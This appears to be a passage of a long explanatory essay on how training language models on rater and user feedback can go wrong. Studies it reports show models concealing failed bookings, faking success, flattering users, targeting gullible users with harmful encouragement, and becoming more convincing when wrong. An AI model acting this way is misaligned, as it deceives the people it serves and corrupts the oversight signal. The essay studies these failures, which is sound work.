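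Three psychiatrists are too few to show how divided the profession is, and Jafari and colleagues present the study only as proof that such disagreement exists. The intraclass correlation can also be low because the replies are similar in quality, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. But carelessness is an unlikely explanation, given the consistent gaps and the interviews. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met in person. In field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement on some conditions had a kappa as low as 0.20.

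Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on opinion polls. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered a survey question gave an almost unrelated answer when asked again later. They had answered without having an opinion. A rater scoring a routine greeting may do the same. On harder questions, she may form a preference on the spot from whatever catches her attention, so a different wording would have produced a different choice.

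Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistent raters affect the results in two public collections of ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' answers leaned in particular directions, so they did not cancel out. However, the 18.6% is not the share of labels that were wrong, because removing any large group of raters would overturn some close votes, and an inconsistent rater may still be right.

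Consistency tests also miss cases where raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each will repeat their own answers next week, and a company might conclude that they have different values when it only needed to write clearer instructions.

### Who reacts, and how rarely

Hired raters at least judge everything the company gives them, whereas users choose whether to react, and few do. At Meta, users gave a heart to about one chatbot message in a thousand.

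Users who give such feedback may not represent those who don't. Suppose 90% of an assistant's replies satisfy the people who get them, and that one satisfied user in 1,000 taps thumbs-up while one dissatisfied user in 100 taps thumbs-down. Of 100,000 replies, 90 would get a thumbs-up and 100 a thumbs-down, so a good assistant would appear to disappoint most people. The company could still compare two versions fairly if satisfied and dissatisfied users each responded at the same rate to both, but a new version can change those rates, as Meta's chatbot may have done with its early goodbyes.

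The messages people type in a conversation provide more feedback to study. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Praise was rare. They defined feedback broadly, counting it as a complaint when a user rephrased a request or asked for something the reply had left out.

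Liu and colleagues found little praise, and some of it was suspect. The conversations came from a site where people test and rank anonymous models (LMSYS) and a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs (WildChat). In both, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples Liu and colleagues read, users praised a model for answering improper requests. Some were attempting a jailbreak and used praise to encourage the model to go further. Training on all praise would reward the model for giving in to these users.

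Implicit feedback avoids part of this problem, because everyone who uses the product produces it. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues reported an early example from eBay in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). Users' one-to-five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to improve the translation system, but signals from how people used the site's search did improve it. These signals still leave out anyone who disliked the product enough to stop using it.

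### Whether complaints make a model better

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints are useful for training. They collected requests that had led to a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, once given the complaint and once given only the original request. They then trained two small, older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. For comparison, they used new answers to random requests.

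The trained models took two tests, both scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat conversations:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
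| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint led to better scores on the short questions in MT-Bench and much worse scores on the detailed requests in WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, the MT-Bench gain shrank for Vicuna and vanished for Mistral, while the WildBench losses remained. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns from complaints to guess what users want but haven't said. This helps with a vague question but hurts when the user has already spelled out what they want.

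The software that looked for complaints also performed poorly. When tested on the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback only appears too noisy to be useful because of how researchers measure it. In their main experiment, a model planted one error in each good answer. For example, it deleted the condition from a command so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A second model then tried to improve each damaged answer, with or without a simulated complaint that explained the fix.

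Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of 2,000 damaged answers without the complaint and 95.6% with it. Vaguer complaints helped less. In a smaller test, telling the model only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised its success rate by about 3 percentage points. The same feedback raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller and weaker model, by about 10 points.

They then used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini's revisions dealt with the user's problem 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% of the time when it wasn't. With the complaint, Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

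Next, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint had dealt with the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen had. Otherwise it chose the other revision or called a tie. In a related test with planted errors, the judge tended to miss the same errors that a model could not fix without help. Correcting a dangerous command and recognising the correction both require the knowledge that the command is dangerous.

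The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues had seen the same preference when their reward model compared two kinds of new answer from GPT-4o-mini to LMSYS requests. The model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was not. Both teams therefore found that automatic judges undervalue a correction when they aren't shown the reason for it, but they disagree about how much of the disappointing result this explains.

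A general bias in GPT-4 against corrected answers probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests with the same instructions, so such a bias should have lowered both scores, but training on complaints raised one and lowered the other.

The studies also differ in how they used feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it to revise individual answers and trained no model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. A complaint that is very useful for fixing one reply can still be poor training data. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says she is vegan, the model should change her recipe but not everyone's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model filter out complaints of this kind, which removed about half of the real complaints. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter.

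The results on real complaints are also less certain than those on planted errors. With planted errors, the researchers knew the right answer, and their automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the error agreed well with a human's judgement (a kappa of 0.81). With real complaints, the check assessed whether the revision had done what the user wanted, and agreed much less with a human's judgement (a kappa of 0.24). This check also favours the revision whose writer had read the complaint, and it could count giving in to a mistaken user as a success. The results are therefore strong evidence that a precise, correct complaint contains information the model lacks, but they give little indication of how many real complaints are precise and correct.

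### Preferring advice that does harm

A user's judgement can also be sincere and well informed about the reply, yet still be bad for her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in people who asked chatbots about their personal lives. The study covered 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

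The researchers first measured how often the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

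Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The rates exclude replies that took no clear side, and for the advice requests, the typical model took one in only about 900 of roughly 3,000 replies.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set one version to affirm users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other to disagree with them.

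People who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had been affirmed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

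Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, participants trusted the reply less if they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

A reward model that accurately predicted these quality ratings would score the affirming reply higher. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so they did not show directly that user feedback made the 11 models sycophantic. But an Anthropic paper quoted in Fortune (2026) found that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses".

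The choice of comparison also limits what the experiments show. Participants got either support or disapproval, with nothing in between, because the researchers found that people often read a neutral reply as agreement. People may prefer flattery to criticism and still like a tactful, balanced answer best. The study measured intentions shortly after one exchange and did not track participants' relationships afterwards. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was to blame.

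### Praise that depends on what came before

In all of these measurements, a judgement is treated as a comment on one reply. The dog-training experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues shows that it can also be a comment on the learner's history. They recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

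The researchers had secretly scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Its first step was therefore identical for everyone, but the average score was not:

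| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less praise as training goes on, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain this result, because all the trainers in this study had done the same amount of work.

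MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people grade an action by its advantage over what the learner usually does. If the detour is worth 6 and crossing the green squares is worth 3, a dog that used to cross them earns 6 − 3 = +3 for taking the detour. If the best route is worth 8, a dog that used to take it earns 6 − 8 = −2 for taking the detour. This explains why trainers praised the first dog and punished the second, but it predicts a score of zero for a dog that had always taken the detour. Trainers punished that dog too, perhaps because they had lost patience with its failure to improve.

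The researchers think this kind of feedback is useful when the learner interprets it correctly. A trainer can praise a mediocre step while it is still progress and punish it later, which guides the learner to the best route in stages. Their COACH algorithm treats each score as an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

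People expect more as a model improves, which makes their old feedback misleading to a central learner in a way that no rater could correct. If the server pools praise from people used to a weak model with complaints from people used to a better one, the differences look like noise or taste, even though everyone judged sincerely by their expectations at the time. A steady rate of thumbs-ups over a year could also hide a large improvement, because people's expectations rose with it.

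### Raters who hand the work to a model

A rating may not come from a person. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a detector for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is old and applies to writing, which takes more effort than choosing the better of two answers. But comparing two long research reports is also slow, so a rater paid by the task has a similar reason to paste them into a chatbot.

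Agreement rates would do little to expose raters who secretly copy a model's choices. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with people around 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed among themselves. If 40% of raters copied a model, overall agreement would rise from 80% to about 82%, which would look to the company like slightly better data. But where the models shared a blind spot, as Gemini's judges did with errors they could not fix, the company would lose the corrections that only a person could have supplied.

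## Feedback from people who cannot see the result

A rater can do her own work, pay attention, say exactly what she thinks, and still approve a failure because it looked like a success. Raters made this mistake with OpenAI's robot that held its gripper in front of the camera. An assistant that works in the background creates many more such cases. For example, a user who asks it to file a refund claim may see its message that the claim was filed, but not the error that the web form returned.

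Training on users' approval can favor a policy that hides its failures. For example, policy A completes 70% of its tasks and reports every failure, so users approve 70% of its attempts. Policy B completes only 60% but conceals half of its failures, so users approve the 60% that succeeded and another 20% that only seemed to, for a total of 80%. A central learner that ranks policies by approval therefore places B above A, although B fails a third more often.

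If a policy succeeds with probability s and conceals a share h of its failures, its approval rate is

s + h(1 − s)

For policy A, learning to conceal one failure in ten would raise approval by three percentage points, as much as raising its success rate from 70% to 73%. Training reinforces whichever change occurs first, and hiding an error message is often easier than fixing the error. Concealment also weakens the reward for raising the success rate. For policy B, another point of success adds only half a point of approval, because users already approved of half the failures it replaces. A policy that conceals every failure gets 100% approval however often it succeeds, so training on approval can't improve its success rate.

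### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a general theory. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, a condition called partial observability. She forms a belief about the rest and judges the attempt by its average value across the possibilities. If s is everything that happened in an attempt, G(s) is its true value to her and o(s) is what she sees, her estimate is

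G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

Here B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability she assigns to s′ after seeing o(s). Her choices between attempts follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always look the same to her, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. RLHF then trains the policy to make its attempts look as good as possible to her.

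An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's attempts and use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and the rater's estimates of its value are higher on average.
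- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, but its true value is lower. It gives up something of value to make its good work visible.

"Deceptive" refers to the false beliefs that the rater ends up with, and the definition doesn't require the system to intend them.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by the rater's estimates but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not by her estimates. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. This follows because a policy's estimated value minus its true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The first policy has the higher estimated value and the lower true value, so its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both. If A and B are the only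 policies available and a success is worth 1, A's estimated and true values are both 0.7, while B's are 0.8 and 0.6. B's average overestimation error is 0.2, so B shows deceptive inflation.

One of Lang and colleagues' examples of overjustification is an agent that installs NumPy, a software package. A successful installation normally writes nothing to the log, but the agent can choose a mode that writes pages of detail the user would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10 to her, a success with the long log 8, and no installation 0. If she thinks a blank log means success only 60% of the time, she values it at 6. Training then favours the long log, even though a success with it is worth 2 less to her than a quiet one.

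Trusting the agent more would create a different problem. If she thinks a blank log means success 90% of the time, she values it at 9, even if the agent never tried to install anything. A real attempt sometimes fails and writes an error to the log, so skipping the installation earns more on average. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the agent trained on a sceptical rater's choices wrote long logs, and the one trained on a trusting rater's choices skipped the installation.

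A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would estimate its value correctly on average. But when a service changes its model every few hours, its users have little chance to learn how often the current version hides a failure.

### When the true reward can be recovered

A developer who knows what raters see and believe can try to work backwards, looking for the true values that would lead people with those beliefs to make the choices they made. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback then determines G, up to a constant, exactly when

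ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the attempts' values that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she sees. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could come from changing the rewards for situations within an attempt. If a nonzero change is in both sets, it alters what the rater wants without altering any of her choices.

The NumPy example meets the condition, so a developer could recover the true reward. The condition fails in another example, where an agent installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and can add a command that discards error messages. A successful installation looks the same with or without this command. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, she makes the same choices whether a successful installation is worth 10 to her in either case, or 15 with the command and 5 without it. No amount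 of feedback could rule out the second set of values, which would encourage the agent to discard errors.

In four small simulated tests, correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward ambiguous. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Finding out what raters believe is a harder problem, because beliefs vary from person to person and nobody has a belief about every line of a long log.

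### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in real people. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

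The researchers compared models before and after RLHF, using two different reward models for the reading task. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose sharply:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase (percentage points) |
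|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read.

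Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but later work has weakened that claim. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, during training, it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little except the policy's persuasiveness.

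Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

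The critics did not ask people to judge the new model's answers or repeat the programming experiment themselves. The software had also cut about a third of the programming prompts. In the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

Wen's team replied there that many training systems cut text short, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. But their evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The human results still show that a policy trained by a judge who can't check the source can become better at misleading people who can check it only briefly, but they are weak evidence about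 training in which the judge has the information it needs.

### Singling out susceptible users

Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model they judge, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small models that had already been through safety training, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained them further on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, another language model supplied their reactions, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst reactions.

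In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. If a user mistakenly thanked the assistant for such a booking, the central learner would learn from a failed attempt. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), the share of failed attempts among a model's lessons strongly predicted how badly the model ended up.

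In another setting, users were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In one version, only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging them, and the researchers gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Such targeting earns the most approval. If every user approves only the kind of reply she prefers, giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement earns 2%, and giving each group what it prefers earns 100%. The company would see a gain of two percentage points over good advice for everyone, and someone who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one harmful reply.

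Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues had more success when they used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. But in the booking setting, this replaced false confirmations with subtler attempts to talk users out of the trip.

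No real users took part. The researchers designed the susceptible users, so the experiments show what training can do if such people exist, but not how many there are. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is probably not a quirk of one small model.

There is some evidence that real people approve of advice that works against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful. The researchers gave the adviser its objective directly, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback would have taught it to mislead.

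Other work connects training more closely with misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Li, Liu and colleagues extended Lang's theory to agents that use tools in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026). They report that several kinds of deception emerged in small open models, and that training alongside a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt reduced the deception.

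Newer commercial models vary widely in how often they deceive. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents under pressure, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. The judge flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro most often and GPT-6 Astra rarely, and found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs with a clear verdict. For most models, the most common form of deception was falsification. These results don't show whether user feedback caused the deception, but the differences between models suggest that developers have some control over it.

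### Judging with time, tools or the outcome

People can judge better when they have more time, better tools or help. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen's reading task, so careful readers could answer the questions that misled people who had three minutes. Tools helped less in the programming task, because the model had trained on the kind of simple tests that people tended to write. Another model can also help a rater look for mistakes, but the rater then depends on that model's judgement.

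In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that showing a simulated customer the outcome of a purchase made a large difference. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on the customer's judgements. One version learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out.

They then recruited 200 people to test the chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the shop's list did not show. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

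| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision was worth −1 if the participant bought something that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and at most 1, if they met the requirement at the lowest price. The chatbots scored almost the same on the first rating, with the more harmful one slightly ahead. A company that collected only this rating would have had no reason to replace the more harmful chatbot.

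Some online services could collect similar evidence. A shop can ask for a rating after a parcel arrives, or record whether the customer returns the product. A travel company can check whether a booking exists before training its model on the user's thanks. Cursor already measures whether an edit stays in a programmer's code, which gives bugs more time to appear than an immediate reaction does.

Waiting for the outcome conflicts with the need for fresh data. With a five-hour training cycle like Composer's, the central learner could complete 14 cycles in the three days it takes a parcel to arrive. The company would have to train on older data, update less often, or use early reactions and check later whether they predicted the outcome.

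Some people never learn the outcome. A traveller with a false booking confirmation will discover the problem at the airport, but may never learn of it if the assistant talks them out of the trip. Participants in Liang and colleagues' experiment who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so they would not have marked a chatbot down for wrongly putting them off a good product.

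Medical and legal advice is especially hard to judge by its results. Someone who is wrongly told that a mole is harmless may not find out for years. Someone who gets bad advice about a cold will probably recover anyway and may thank the assistant. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute, long after the user has given the draft a thumbs-up. A company can pay specialists to judge such advice, but they may disagree, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, and they usually see only the text, not what happened to the patient or client.

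## How feedback errors spread and grow

The same rate of false acceptances does more harm to a system that often fails than to one that usually succeeds. Suppose a company trains its assistant on attempts that users seem to approve of, and its software accepts 30% of the successes and 3% of the failures. If the assistant succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 200 successes and 800 failures. The software accepts 60 of the successes and 24 of the failures, so 29% of the training examples are failures, even though a success is ten times as likely to be accepted as a failure. If the assistant succeeds 60% of the time, the software accepts 180 successes and 12 failures, and only 6% of the training examples are failures.

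If s is the success rate, and the software accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, then failures make up this share of the lessons:

b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + as)

| Success rate | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 80% | 2% |

For a given success rate, the share of failures among an assistant's lessons depends only on the ratio of b, the fraction of failures the filter accepts, to a, the fraction of successes it accepts. A filter that accepts 10% of successes and 1% of failures produces the same mix as one that accepts 30% and 3%, but a third as many lessons. Errors can also compound. If bad lessons cut the assistant's success rate from 40% to 20%, the share of failures among its next lessons more than doubles, even though the filter is no worse.

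### A small model retrained every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp measured what such errors do over many rounds of training. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters, very small by current standards, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, software trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted that day, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. The model then took a test on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some with other models or tasks. Most covered two simulated weeks, and the longest covered a year.

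He compared five judges. Four of them appear here, with the model's average score after 14 days:

| What chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| (No training) | 14.2 |

Models that learned only from their own judgement averaged 55 after a week, not far below the 62 of models that learned from true outcomes, but then lost most of their gain. Kongsilp let five models that learned from both their own judgement and the user's feedback continue for a year, and they ended at an average of 5.

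The fifth judge was a separate small model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result. Kongsilp froze it so the learner could not change how it was judged. The judge's first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. He then made the simulated users more realistic, so some were polite about failures. One asked for men's loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. The judge's second version gave this reaction the top score.

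On the first night, three of the five models trained with that version each learned from between one and three such farewells. By the next day they scored between 0 and 3. From then on they had almost only failures to learn from, and they never recovered. The other two models reached scores of 55 and 57.

The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and abstained if not. On recorded reactions, it misread only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after a single polite give-up. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though no more than a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned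 from about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the models that used true outcomes. Kongsilp suspects that having so few lessons played a part, but notes that models with even fewer had held their gains for two weeks.

In the last experiment, the model served simulated airline and retail customers who could not see whether the company's database recorded what they had asked for. The judge correctly recognized when customers were thankful, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. In airline conversations recorded before any training, it accepted 30% of the failures and only 6% of the successes, so picking conversations at random would have produced training data with a smaller share of failures. Some airline tasks succeed only if the model refuses the request, which may explain why customers so rarely thanked it when it succeeded.

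A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from passing 23% of test tasks to passing 4% after 30 days of these lessons. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The evidence that the lessons were filled with failures that received thanks is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much damage those failures did.

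Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence, since every model starts at about the same level. Of the 20 models that had a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

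These results come from one author's work with small models and simulated users. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so a subtler skill might not collapse so abruptly. Kongsilp also designed the third judge after seeing the second one fail, and its instructions include an example almost identical to the reaction that the second one had judged wrongly.

Each model also learned from one user at a time and received at most six lessons from its separate judge on the first night, so a single mistake had a large effect. A central learner that pools feedback from thousands of users would dilute a single misreading, but not a recurring error, such as a judge that misclassifies politeness as approval across all users.

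### When the release tests share the mistake

OpenAI had that kind of problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

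The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and each of two changes gives the flattering reply 0.6 points more. Either change alone leaves the flattering reply 0.4 points behind, so training still favours the frank one, but both together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up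 and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test was not an independent check, because OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. If people rate flattery highly, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same bias affects both the training and the test.

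Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to a few people's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

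OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. The sycophancy tests address the fault it had just found. Before anyone had decided to measure that fault, only the hands-on testers had picked up on it, through a vague unease about the model.

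### Pushing too hard on a learned score

Training can also go wrong even when every label is accurate. Because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, it may overrate some answers, and the policy can drift towards them. The scores it gives then keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labeled, then either selected answers that scored well on the smaller models or trained a model to produce them. This let them track the true score at every stage, which would have been very expensive with human raters.

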